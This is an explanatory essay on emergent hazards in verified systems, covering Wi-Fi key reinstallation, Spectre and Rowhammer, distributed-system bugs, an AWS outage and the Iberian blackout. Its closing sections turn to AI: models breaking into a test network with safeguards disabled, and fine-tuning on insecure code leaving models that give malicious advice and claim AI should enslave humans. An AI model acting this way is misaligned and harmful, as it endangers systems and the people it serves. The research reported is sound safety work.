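However, this approach works only if someone knows that the quantity is dangerous. Nobody could have set a safe dose of X-rays before Röntgen discovered them, and for some years afterwards people worked with them unprotected. The list is also short only for physical injury. A bank or a hospital records system can harm people through fraud, disclosure or a wrong entry, which physical measurements such as temperature don't detect.

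Something must also be able to act on the hazard in time. "The cars must not collide" is a clear requirement on an icy road, but stating it doesn't stop a car. Woods's point about finite resources also applies, because an event can exceed what a barrier can withstand even if everybody knows what the barrier is for.

### Closing off pathways

Engineers can also prevent whole classes of interactions without listing each one. Rushby divides unintended interactions into those that use an unintended pathway and those that send unexpected behaviour along an intended one.

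Older airliners had separate computers for each function. A faulty autopilot might send bad data to the flight management system, but it could not stop that system from calculating. In newer aircraft many functions share processors and networks, so a faulty program might overwrite another program's memory, monopolise the processor or block other programs' messages. Partitioning restores the old separation. A small, heavily checked program called a separation kernel gives each function its own share of the processor and memory, and extra components on the network limit when each function may transmit. Rushby reports that the configuration data for such a system can run to many megabytes.

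Partitioning deals with part of the pattern in which A and B work together until C disrupts them. If the computer has no channel from C to A or B, nobody has to predict how C might fail. Rushby says that properties established earlier still hold when engineers add a component to a partitioned system.

Partitioning alone establishes only that information does not flow along certain paths. Suppose secret data must pass through a program that removes the sensitive parts before it reaches an unclassified network. Partitioning ensures that no data bypasses the program, but not that the program removes the right parts. Safety usually depends on what the components do together, so engineers still have to verify the interactions they want.

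Components can also affect each other through the physical machine, along pathways that no kernel controls. Rushby calls these "pathways through the plant" and cites Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks. Heat, vibration, leaking fluid and a shared power supply can connect components that have no link on the diagram. Engineers can add distance, firewalls or armour, but each blocks particular kinds of influence, so someone has to think of those kinds first.

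### Finding assumptions and watching them

For interactions along known pathways, engineers can try to discover what W needs to contain. Rushby calls this the dual of hazard analysis, because negating a scenario that breaks the design gives an assumption the design depends on. In his study of two identical processors with a checker, he used a model checker to find a failure, added an assumption that excluded it, and repeated this until the proof succeeded with four assumptions. Two excluded double faults, which engineers might dismiss as improbable, and one excluded the surprising case in which two healthy processors receive different wrong inputs and still agree.

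He found that case because he had left the processors' calculation unspecified. The usual shortcut is to use a simple one, such as "add 1". Adding 1 to different numbers always gives different answers, so the processors could never have agreed by accident and the failure would have stayed hidden. Leaving out that detail exposed the failure because the model then allowed every possible calculation instead of one. But this sort of search can vary only what is in the model, in this case the input and the calculation, so it would not have found a fire in the equipment bay.

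Once engineers have written an assumption down, a monitor can check it while the system runs. Rushby suggests treating a component as failed when it violates an assumption that others rely on. Some aircraft systems have a very simple monitor that checks the safety property itself and shuts down the main component if the property fails. Systems with several layers of backup generally cope better with a component that stops than with one that malfunctions.

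A monitor can respond to a cause that the model leaves out. The controller in the braking example could compare the deceleration it achieves with the 8 that the proof assumes, which would reveal a shortfall whether the cause was ice, oil or worn brake pads. But the shortfall appears only under hard braking, which is too late at a gap of 20 metres. A monitor is useful only if it gives warning while a safe action is still possible. It is also limited to checking assumptions that someone wrote down, or quantities that the missing factor happens to affect.

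### When a larger world model pays

Adding to a model takes time and money, and many additions don't change what the machine should do. In *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?*, Damm and Finkbeiner (2011) ask when extending the perimeter, the set of real-world phenomena that the model includes, improves the controller.

Their example is a driver assistance system that should above all keep the car safe and, if possible, avoid braking. In the simple model, an obstacle somewhere ahead triggers a warning. If the car then fails to brake, it may crash or pass safely, because the model does not record the obstacle's lane. The larger model includes lanes, and the warning appears only if the obstacle is in the car's lane.

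| Strategy | Simple model | Model with lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Never brake | May crash after a warning | Crashes after a warning |
| Brake only after a warning | Safe unless a tyre fails, but may brake needlessly | Safe unless a tyre fails, and brakes only when it must |
| Always brake | Brakes needlessly | Brakes needlessly |

No strategy guarantees safety in either model, since a tyre may fail just as an obstacle appears. Damm and Finkbeiner therefore compare strategies case by case. When a model settles every outcome, one strategy "remorsefreely dominates" another if it does at least as well against every sequence of disturbances, so nobody who chose it would later wish they had chosen the other. In the simple model, no strategy dominates the others, because a driver who brakes may later find that braking was unnecessary, and a driver who does not may hit something. Adding lanes to the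 model helps, because braking only after a warning then dominates the other two strategies.

Damm and Finkbeiner call a world model optimal if it already contains a strategy that will stay dominant however anyone refines the model. They prove that a computer can check whether a model is optimal. The check covers refinements that nobody has written, with variables that nobody has named, so it looks like a test for whether the analysts have thought of enough. Damm and Finkbeiner write that designers can use it to ensure that no objective fails because the model includes too few phenomena.

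That promise depends on their definition of a refinement. The refined model may contain only behaviour that the original allows. Adding lanes is a refinement, because the simple model allowed both a crash and a safe passage, and the lane determines which one happens. Adding friction does not refine the braking model, because in that model full braking always achieves 8. On ice the car does something that the original model ruled out, so a check for optimality would not consider it. Similarly, if the first model had assumed that braking always works, tyre failure would have been outside every refinement. Analysts can use the method to show that they need no finer distinctions among the behaviours their model allows, but not to show that the model allows enough behaviours.

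Later work applies the same idea to what one controller needs to know about another. In an example from Damm and colleagues, a car has to reach an exit while another car drives alongside in the lane it needs. Whether the first car speeds up or slows down, the other may do the same, so no strategy is dominant. If the other car signals its next move, one becomes dominant. Their algorithm computes the most general assumption about the other car under which a dominant strategy exists, leaving that car as much freedom as possible. The algorithm again searches among the moves that the model contains.

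### What is still in dispute

Defenders of proof and their critics disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both can accept that a bound on speed or temperature covers countless scenarios at once, without anyone having to list them all. But defenders cannot prove W. Somebody has to judge that the real world stays within the behaviours the model allows, and tests, experience and monitoring can support that judgement but cannot prove it.

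The critics have not shown that any engineered system had a hazard that no vocabulary could describe. McCarthy's missing rowlock and Hempel's draught are easy to describe once somebody mentions them. X-rays come closest to such a hazard, because for a time physicists had no term for what was dangerous. But they later acquired one, and few machines depend on undiscovered physics. The claim that every model leaves something out is much better supported, and it is compatible with the view that another model would have included what was missing.

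The remaining question is mostly how often a missing factor causes harm despite the general safeguards. A forgotten scenario matters little if a cut-out or a wide margin still prevents the harm, but the missing factor can also defeat the safeguard. For example, ice lengthens the stopping distance, and the driver may not detect it until braking. Arguing about vocabularies can't establish how common such cases are.

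## What failures of verified and well-studied systems show

Case histories show how hazards get past competent engineers. In the five cases below, people had proved something about the system, or had studied systems of its kind for years, before the hazard came to light. Four questions make the cases comparable:

- Could the model in use at the time express the hazard?
- Had anyone described it beforehand?
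- Did somebody later derive it from a richer model?
- Did further hazards then appear outside the richer model?

If somebody described a hazard beforehand, it was possible to anticipate, even if the analysts' own model left it out. A hazard that analysts can derive from a richer model supports Rushby's view that emergence is relative to a model, but if new hazards keep appearing outside each richer model, that supports the view that no model is complete.

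### A Wi-Fi protocol with a proof

WPA2 encrypts the traffic between a device and a Wi-Fi access point. They first agree on a key through a handshake of four messages:

1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The device replies with a random number of its own. Both sides calculate a session key from the two numbers and a secret they already share, such as the Wi-Fi password.
3. The access point confirms that it has the key.
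4. The device installs the key and confirms that it has done so.

The device then encrypts each message using the key and a counter, which starts at 0 and goes up by one each time. The key and the counter together generate a string of bits, K. The device combines K with the message M by an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If the counter ever repeats, so does K, and an eavesdropper can combine the two encrypted messages:

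(M₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (M₂ ⊕ K) = M₁ ⊕ M₂.

K cancels out, so anyone who can guess one message can work out the other.

Radio messages often get lost, so the standard requires the access point to resend message 3 if it doesn't receive message 4, the confirmation. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how an attacker between the two sides could exploit this. The attacker blocks message 4, so the access point resends message 3. The device then installs the same key again, which resets the counter to 0. Both sides follow the standard throughout, so this is an emergent hazard in the strict sense.

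Researchers published a proof of the handshake's security in 2005. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) explains that they proved the negotiated key stays secret, and that it does stay secret in this attack. Users also needed a guarantee that no device would reuse a counter with the same key, but nobody had stated this requirement, which is Rushby's unwritten property S.

Even if they had stated it, their model would not have revealed the attack. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, identify three simplifications in the 2005 proof. It left out the properties of the encryption, left out most of the counters, and treated the handshake as a sequence with no repeated steps. Any one of these was enough to hide the attack, so analysts could have corrected two of them and still missed it.

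Cryptographers knew that repeated counters were dangerous, and the standard described both the resending and the reset, but for more than a decade nobody seems to have connected these facts. When an examiner asked Vanhoef in July 2016 whether WPA2 was secure, he thought it seemed secure because there had been no attacks in 14 years and there was a proof. He found the flaw after wondering what would happen if a program called its key-installing function twice.

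The first repairs did not fully work. The Register (2018) reported that Vanhoef and Piessens had found that the updated standard still let attackers make devices reinstall the group key, which protects messages broadcast to every device. Some of the new attacks used a power-saving sleep mode that seems unrelated to security.

Cremers and colleagues then built a model that included the repeated steps, the counters and the sleep mode, with any number of devices and sessions. To be cautious, they assumed that an attacker who sees one repeated counter learns the whole key, which overstates the danger. Without the repairs, the key reinstallation attacks occur in the model. With two of the repairs in place, they used a program called Tamarin to prove that the keys stay secret and that each side is talking to the right partner. The proof rules out a much larger class of attacks than the ones already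 known.

It did not rule out other vulnerabilities. In Kr00k, some Wi-Fi chips kept transmitting after a device had disconnected, contrary to the standard. *Fragment and Forge* (Vanhoef, 2021) described three further design flaws in how Wi-Fi splits and combines messages, a part of the standard that the 2020 model had not included.

*Emergent Behavior in Cybersecurity* (Xu, 2014) argues that such effects are inherent to computer security and gives a simple example. Suppose every computer in a network of n can infect every other. The infection dies out if n − 1 is less than the ratio of the cleaning rate to the infection rate. If that ratio is 10, networks of 8 and 7 computers can each clear the infection, but the combined network of 15 cannot. The hazard arises only when the networks are combined, but anyone who knows the ratio can predict it with one subtraction. The Wi-Fi flaw was harder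 to find because nobody had a formula for identifying which features to combine.

### A verified kernel on real hardware

A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in the seL4 kernel do what its specification requires. Their stated assumptions included that the hardware works correctly. Two later discoveries about hardware put that assumption in doubt but did not expose any mistake in the proof.

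Rowhammer is one example. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of tiny cells, and rapidly reading one row many thousands of times can make cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues caused such errors in 110 of 129 memory modules, and the next year researchers at Google used the effect to take over a computer running Linux. A program could change memory that it had no permission to touch. The seL4 proof assumes that memory changes only when something writes to it.

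Chip engineers had known since the 1970s that memory cells can disturb one another, but kernel designers had little reason to study this. Klein's team could in principle have assumed that any bit might change at any time. That model would have covered Rowhammer, but they could have proved almost nothing with it, just as no gap between cars is safe if the brakes may fail. A useful model has to limit which bits can flip. Some defences assumed that only the rows next to the one being read were at risk, but in 2021 another team at Google showed, with an attack called Half-Double, that bits could also flip two rows away.

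The other discovery, Spectre, became public in January 2018. Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early:

1. A program checks that a requested position in a list is valid before reading it.
2. The processor guesses that it is valid and reads ahead, although the position actually lies outside the list, where a secret is stored.
3. Still working ahead, the processor uses the secret to choose another piece of memory, and copies that piece into its fast cache.
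4. The processor discovers the wrong guess and discards the results, but the copy stays in the cache.
5. An attacker times how long different pieces of memory take to read. The fast one gives away the secret.

The seL4 team later proved that the kernel prevents certain information leaks, and stated that the proof did not cover leaks through timing. Computer scientists had discussed timing leaks since the 1970s but had not publicly described this way of producing them.

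Leaks caused by a processor's wrong guesses can be derived from a model that includes those guesses. *Spectector* (2020), by Marco Guarnieri and colleagues, presents such a model and a tool that uses it to detect the leaks in programs. *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems* (2023), by Robert Sison and colleagues, proves that a generic operating system, though not seL4 itself, stops programs from leaking to each other through timing if it either divides each hidden piece of processor state between them or clears it when switching. The proof does not depend on a list of attacks, but it does require hardware that allows this division or clearing, and designers keep adding features. In 2024, the GoFetch attack extracted secret keys through a component of Apple's processors that fetches memory early when a piece of data looks like an address. The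 component does this even if the processor makes no wrong guess about a program's instructions.

### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

The Wi-Fi and kernel cases became well known because something had gone wrong. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) instead picked three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and looked for faults in them. All three store data on several servers at once, and their builders had checked the correctness proofs by computer.

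| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the disk and network | 11 | A server erases its old backup before it has safely written the new one, and a crash in between loses data |
| Specifications | 2 | The specification does not require that the system carry out a repeated request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool can accept incorrect programs |
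| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for faults in the protocols, the rules that keep the servers in agreement. When they analysed known bugs in mature systems without proofs, they found many in the protocols. The comparison suggests that verification worked well where the builders applied it. The bugs in the verified systems were concentrated in a few hundred lines of code that connected the verified part to everything else.

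Most of these failures were familiar kinds of mistake. For example, Chapar used an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated a gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of code to disable the feature that removes duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification.

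Three bugs in Verdi show how fixing one problem can expose another. If a server had been offline while the others handled about 200 requests, the message that brought it up to date was too large for its buffer, and it crashed. With a larger buffer, the message was still too large at about 2,500 requests, because it exceeded the network's size limit. After the researchers fixed both problems, a server more than 500,000 requests behind could make the server helping it run out of stack memory, a type of working memory, and crash. The function that failed came from verified code, but the proof had no variable for stack memory.

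A proof can cover resource limits of this kind. IronFleet's builders had proved that its messages always fit within the network's limit, and Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in IronFleet's connecting code. However, they studied only three research prototypes and caution against generalising from so few.

There is also evidence that more detailed models can reveal faults before they cause an accident. In *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024), researchers modelled parts of ZooKeeper, widely used software for coordinating servers, in finer detail than the rest. They found six severe bugs, and ZooKeeper's developers adopted the fixes.

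### An outage that outlasted its trigger

Amazon Web Services rents computing power to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, its Northern Virginia region began to fail, and many websites and apps failed with it. Amazon traced the failure, in its summary of the event, to the entry for one database, DynamoDB, in the internet's address system.

Amazon had three copies of a program that updated this entry, so that one could fail without harm. Before applying a new plan for the addresses, each copy checked that the plan was newer than the one in force. That night one copy ran so slowly that a second copy applied a much newer plan between the slow copy's check and its update. The slow copy then replaced the new addresses with old ones. The second copy went on to delete outdated plans, including the one now in use, which left the entry with no addresses.

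Programmers have known about such races between checking and acting for decades, and a model checker can find them if it is given a description of the programs. Amazon's engineers were experienced with model checkers. In *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), Chris Newcombe and colleagues report that one found a fault in DynamoDB that took at least 35 steps to produce.

Engineers restored the address entry in under three hours, but customers could not reliably start new virtual servers until the following afternoon, about 11 hours later. Amazon's physical machines hold leases they must renew regularly, and many had lapsed during the outage. When the database came back, the program that manages the leases tried to renew them all. Renewals took so long that they timed out and went back in the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually cleared the backlog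 by limiting new work and restarting some of the machines.

Nathan Bronson and colleagues named this pattern in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A temporary trigger pushes a system into overload, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger is gone. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and its users send 700. After a brief interruption, requests start timing out, and each user's software sends every request twice. The load is now 1,400, so requests keep timing out and the load stays at 1,400. Engineers have to cut the users' own requests below 500 to break the loop. If users had been sending only 400, the doubled load would have been 800 and the service would have recovered on its own.

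Newcombe and colleagues had warned about this type of overload ten years before the outage. They wrote that they could find logical errors with formal models but had no practical way to predict slowdowns driven by feedback in a real system. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, published a few months before the outage, Rebecca Isaacs and colleagues proposed methods for finding such overloaded states with simplified mathematical models and simulations. The general pattern was therefore well understood, but Amazon's engineers could not use it to predict which of their many feedback loops would fail next.

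### A blackout from too much voltage

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The collapse took less than 90 seconds and left more than 50 million people without electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the blackout as the first ever caused by overvoltage.

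The voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Long lines that carry little current produce it and raise the voltage. Several things combined that day:

- The power flow had begun to oscillate during the morning. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure that damped the oscillations but left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose.
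- Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, when the voltage was low. They had to reconnect them by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the capacity was connected.
- Many solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. When their output fell, they absorbed less, even if the voltage was already too high.
- Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required.

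Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high for them. Each one that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the rest. Between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17, three groups of disconnections removed about 2,000 megawatts of generation. Two seconds later, the peninsula's grid lost synchronism with the rest of Europe's. Automatic defences cut off customers to match demand to supply, which can stop a collapse in frequency but does not lower high voltage.

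Many generators had protection settings that did not meet the requirements. But the oscillation procedure worked as operators expected, and so did plants that were not required to respond to the voltage.

Engineers could describe all of this with existing variables, because voltage and reactive power are standard in models of the grid. But their emergency plans reflected experience with earlier blackouts, which had typically followed a sharp drop in voltage, according to Kurmayer in *Iberian Blackout Was ‘First Of Its Kind’, EU Expert Panel Concludes*.

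There had been warnings. Slides by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2025) show how many hours had excessive voltage and how many power plants had tripped because of it. These counts appear to come from a 2023 presentation by the Spanish grid operator. The slides add that renewable plants had for years been required to be capable of controlling voltage, but nobody used the capability. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the head of the utilities' association also says weak voltage control had produced repeated alerts, though her members have an interest in blaming the operator. These warnings concerned individual plants and high voltage readings, and do not show that anybody had predicted a cascade across two countries.

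The panel could explain most of the sequence afterwards, but there were too few measuring devices to reconstruct the oscillations completely, according to Digital Substation. SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026) describes a study that examined billions of possible blackout triggers on Europe's future grid. It found that the risk of blackouts could grow as emissions fall, unless countries spend more on stability and transmission. Spain's competition regulator also warns that nobody has ever fully tested the country's process for restoring power, according to González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*.

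### Comparing the answers

| Case | Could the model in use express it? | Had anyone described it beforehand? | Did a richer model derive it? | Did further hazards appear outside that model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WPA2 | No | The ingredients, but not the attack | Yes | Yes, in message splitting |
| seL4 and Rowhammer | No | The physical effect, but not its use in an attack | Only usefully if it limits which bits can flip | Yes, two rows away |
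| seL4 and Spectre | No | Timing leaks, but not this route | Yes | Yes, through early fetching of memory |
| Three verified distributed systems | Mostly no | Yes, as familiar kinds of mistake | IronFleet's proof already covered message size | Yes, as fixes exposed new limits |
| Amazon outage | The race, yes; the overload, not in practice | Yes, as general patterns | Yes, for the general pattern | Too early to say |
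| Iberian blackout | Yes | High voltage and trips, but apparently not the cascade | Mostly | Too early to say |

The model in use lacked the terms needed to describe the hazard in the Wi-Fi and kernel cases, but not in the Iberian one. Engineers can therefore miss a hazard even when their model has the necessary terms, because they may not ask about the right combination.

Each of the hazards could be captured by some model, and none depended on undiscovered physics. Spectre and the Wi-Fi flaw are the best candidates for hazards that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, since specialists overlooked both for more than a decade. But Vanhoef found the Wi-Fi flaw by asking a question that anyone reading the standard could have asked in 2005, so it is hard to argue that the flaw was impossible to anticipate.

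Where enough time has passed, further hazards have appeared that the richer model also left out. This supports the claim that every model omits something. It also suggests a practical difficulty with Rushby's view, because engineers usually developed the richer model after a failure, and it covered that failure better than the next one.

A hazard can also be described and then forgotten. *Examples of Emergent Safety-Related Properties* (Ladkin, 2022) cites the Boeing 737 MAX. Its hazard analysis assumed that if software drove the tail trim out of control, pilots could cut its power and turn the trim back by hand. Strong aerodynamic forces made this almost impossible. Ladkin writes that people knew this in the 1960s, but that newer generations of designers and pilots seem to have overlooked it.

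### Flaws that a better search found

A hazard that has escaped specialists for years may still have been possible to find, as a recent test of AI models suggests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with strong defences, called Zero Energy. Earlier test networks had contained a weak path for the models to discover, but nobody had deliberately put one in this network.

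AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into a test network without human help in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The network had taken five months to build, with help from a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing.

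The ways into the network existed before the test, but the builders had not found them. Someone who had seen only GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts might have thought the network was secure. Whether a hazard is impossible to anticipate therefore depends on the methods available at the time. A flaw that could not be found one year may cost a few hundred dollars to find the next.

The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The error is a small example of the same problem, since specialists made it while building a network meant to be secure.

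Defenders can use the same ability. When AISI had models search a test version of its own research platform for two weeks, the models found several real problems, including a previously unknown one that let an attacker impersonate other users.

These searches support only limited conclusions about other hazards, for two reasons. The models started with a definition of success, so they were looking for new causal scenarios rather than an unknown kind of harm. They could also experiment on the network itself, including any interactions that a simulation might omit. Searches for hazards in airliners or national power grids usually have to rely on simulation, because nobody can cause thousands of real crashes or blackouts to study them.

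A failed search for flaws is also weak evidence that a system is safe. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model's failure to solve the other 192 did not guarantee that those systems were safe.

### Hindsight and selection

People who know how something turned out tend to think they could have predicted it. Baruch Fischhoff showed this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) by asking people to read about a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge from the text how likely a British victory had been. Readers who did not know the result put the probability at about 34 per cent, while those who had been told that the British won put it at about 57 per cent.

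Judgments about whether anyone described a hazard beforehand are especially prone to this bias. Suppose engineers in an industry write 1,000 warnings, and five come true. Investigators will find that all five accidents had a warning, and may conclude that the industry ignored the obvious. But an engineer reading the warnings as they came in should have expected only one in 200 to come true. Boeing's early advice to look for cracks in the 737's joints stands out now partly because of the later accident on Aloha Flight 243.

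Hindsight also helps people who build richer models. Cremers and colleagues knew about the key reinstallation attacks, so they knew that counters, repeated steps and sleep mode mattered. Their proof that a much larger class of attacks is impossible does not rely on hindsight in this way, because it covers attacks that nobody had shown them. The bugs in ZooKeeper and the flaws in Zero Energy are stronger evidence that people can find hazards in advance, because nobody was working back from a known accident.

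The choice of cases is also a problem, because most of these systems attracted attention by failing or turning out to be vulnerable. The table therefore can't show how common such failures are, since these could be five out of ten such systems or five out of 10,000. It also leaves out hazards that a proof or a review removed before anyone noticed, because these rarely become famous.

Even a careful survey of failures does not tell an engineer how often a given service will fail in a particular way. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Lexiang Huang and colleagues found that at least four of 15 major Amazon outages over a decade were metastable, but that share does not show how often any one service will have a metastable failure. Fonseca and colleagues came closer to a fair sample by choosing their systems before they knew about the bugs, but they studied only three.

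The table is also biased towards hazards that a richer model can explain. Investigators have to understand a failure before anyone can say which model would have revealed it, so the table could not include an accident that nobody explained. These cases therefore cannot show that every hazard can be explained, even though all of them were.

To estimate a rate, researchers would have to choose systems when they enter service, record what each safety analysis covers, and count the failures that it did not cover over a fixed period. They would need many systems, because even if 300 ran for a year without such a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent a year, at 95 per cent confidence.

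## What unexpected behaviour in AI systems shows

An accident usually happens once, to a system that nobody can rebuild and run again. But AI researchers can make hundreds of exact copies of a trained neural network, train each copy further on new data and count how often something unexpected happens.

Developers also have a complete description of the network. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Apart from some deliberate randomness, its output depends only on its input and its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with the file of weights can run the model. But developers design the training process rather than the weights, so they may not know what the model will do until they run it. Someone who knows the rules of the Game of Life but has not yet run a pattern is in much the same position, and in both cases the behaviour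 is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

### A complete description that is hard to read

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a network do and how they produce its behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a change of direction by the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved towards research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

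Another reason, besides difficulty, was that Claude and other models have misbehaved in ways that developers need to investigate now. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read the written reasoning may miss more. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

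Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful. Researchers came to think that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, partly because a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames much of the confusion on the design of early networks. Later design improvements made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer of one such network easy to interpret, with no change in its size or training data.

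Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, researchers who know what each neuron responds to still have to work out what the neurons do together.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller language models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, developers could not predict them from smaller models.

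Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. Scores that give no credit for a partly correct answer can jump while the probability the model assigns to each correct token improves smoothly and predictably. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the dispute.

Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰.

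| Model | Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 50% | 0.1% |
| Second | 60% | 0.6% |
| Third | 70% | 2.8% |
| Fourth | 80% | 10.7% |
| Fifth | 90% | 34.9% |
| Largest | 99% | 90.4% |

A tester who put 100 questions to each of the three smallest models would probably get about zero, one and three correct answers, and might conclude that the models lacked the ability. If the tester measured individual tokens instead, they would see steady progress and could forecast the rise in correct answers. Scoring only whole answers has the same effect as a veil in Adam and Dahleh's sense, because it hides the steady progress that explains the surprise.

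But the jump can still matter for safety. If only a complete answer is dangerous, the danger goes from rare to routine between the fourth model and the largest. This may partly explain why newer OpenAI models broke into AISI's Zero Energy network although an older one never had. A break-in requires many successful steps, so a moderate improvement at each step could greatly increase the chance of completing them all.

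*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews attempts to predict jumps in ability. Scaling laws, formulas relating a model's performance to its size and training, often fail to predict them. Proxy tasks have worked better. These are simpler tests on which small models already show progress, and their results correlate with the later ability. The survey concludes that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but "not entirely unpredictable".

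A proxy task helps only with an ability that somebody has already thought of testing.

### Bad code and a bad character

Emergent misalignment surprised researchers in a different way, because it concerned what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they had trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that had security flaws. When they then asked the model about unrelated subjects, its answers sometimes included malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. The training examples contained nothing of the kind, and a version fine-tuned on secure code did not produce such answers.

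The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions registered in advance, 6 per cent were misaligned, which is a fairer estimate for questions of this general type.

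Before publishing, Betley and colleagues also asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. They did not know which results were real, so hindsight could not influence their answers. The survey is therefore good evidence that most specialists did not expect the effect, though not that it was impossible to anticipate.

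The effect is only partly an emergent hazard, since the code was faulty by design. But the training process worked normally, and neither the original model nor the code contained a plan to enslave anyone. The behaviour arose when the model was trained on the code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that it was surprising because people describe the training as "producing insecure code" and the result as "being generally evil", and the first description gives little hint of the second.

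Later experiments made it harder to say when the effect occurs. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, training each twice with different random seeds. Only two models became misaligned with both seeds, and each had more than 200 billion weights. But Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, produced the effect in all four models they tried, which had between 7 and 27 billion weights. They used subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice instead of code, and 17 to 35 per cent of answers were misaligned. A conclusion from the code experiments that small models were safe would therefore not have held for harmful advice.

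Filtering the data used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, does not seem to prevent the effect either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models whose pretraining data differed in its content about AI. It reports that all four, including the one with filtered data, became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful data sets.

Stopping training early worked better. In one run, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. A developer can do this without knowing why misalignment occurs, but needs a test that detects it.

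### Does the explanation predict new cases?

Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable theme. Their search had three steps:

1. Measure how active each feature is on a set of test questions, before and after harmful fine-tuning.
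2. Rank the features by how much their activity increased.
3. Artificially strengthen or weaken the leading features while the model runs, and see whether its behaviour changes.

This reduced 2.1 million features to ten. The most powerful one, called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

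Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, some of them bad. Fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens a bad character, because that character is likely to give such answers. This also strengthens the character's other habits, so the misbehaviour spreads to unrelated subjects.

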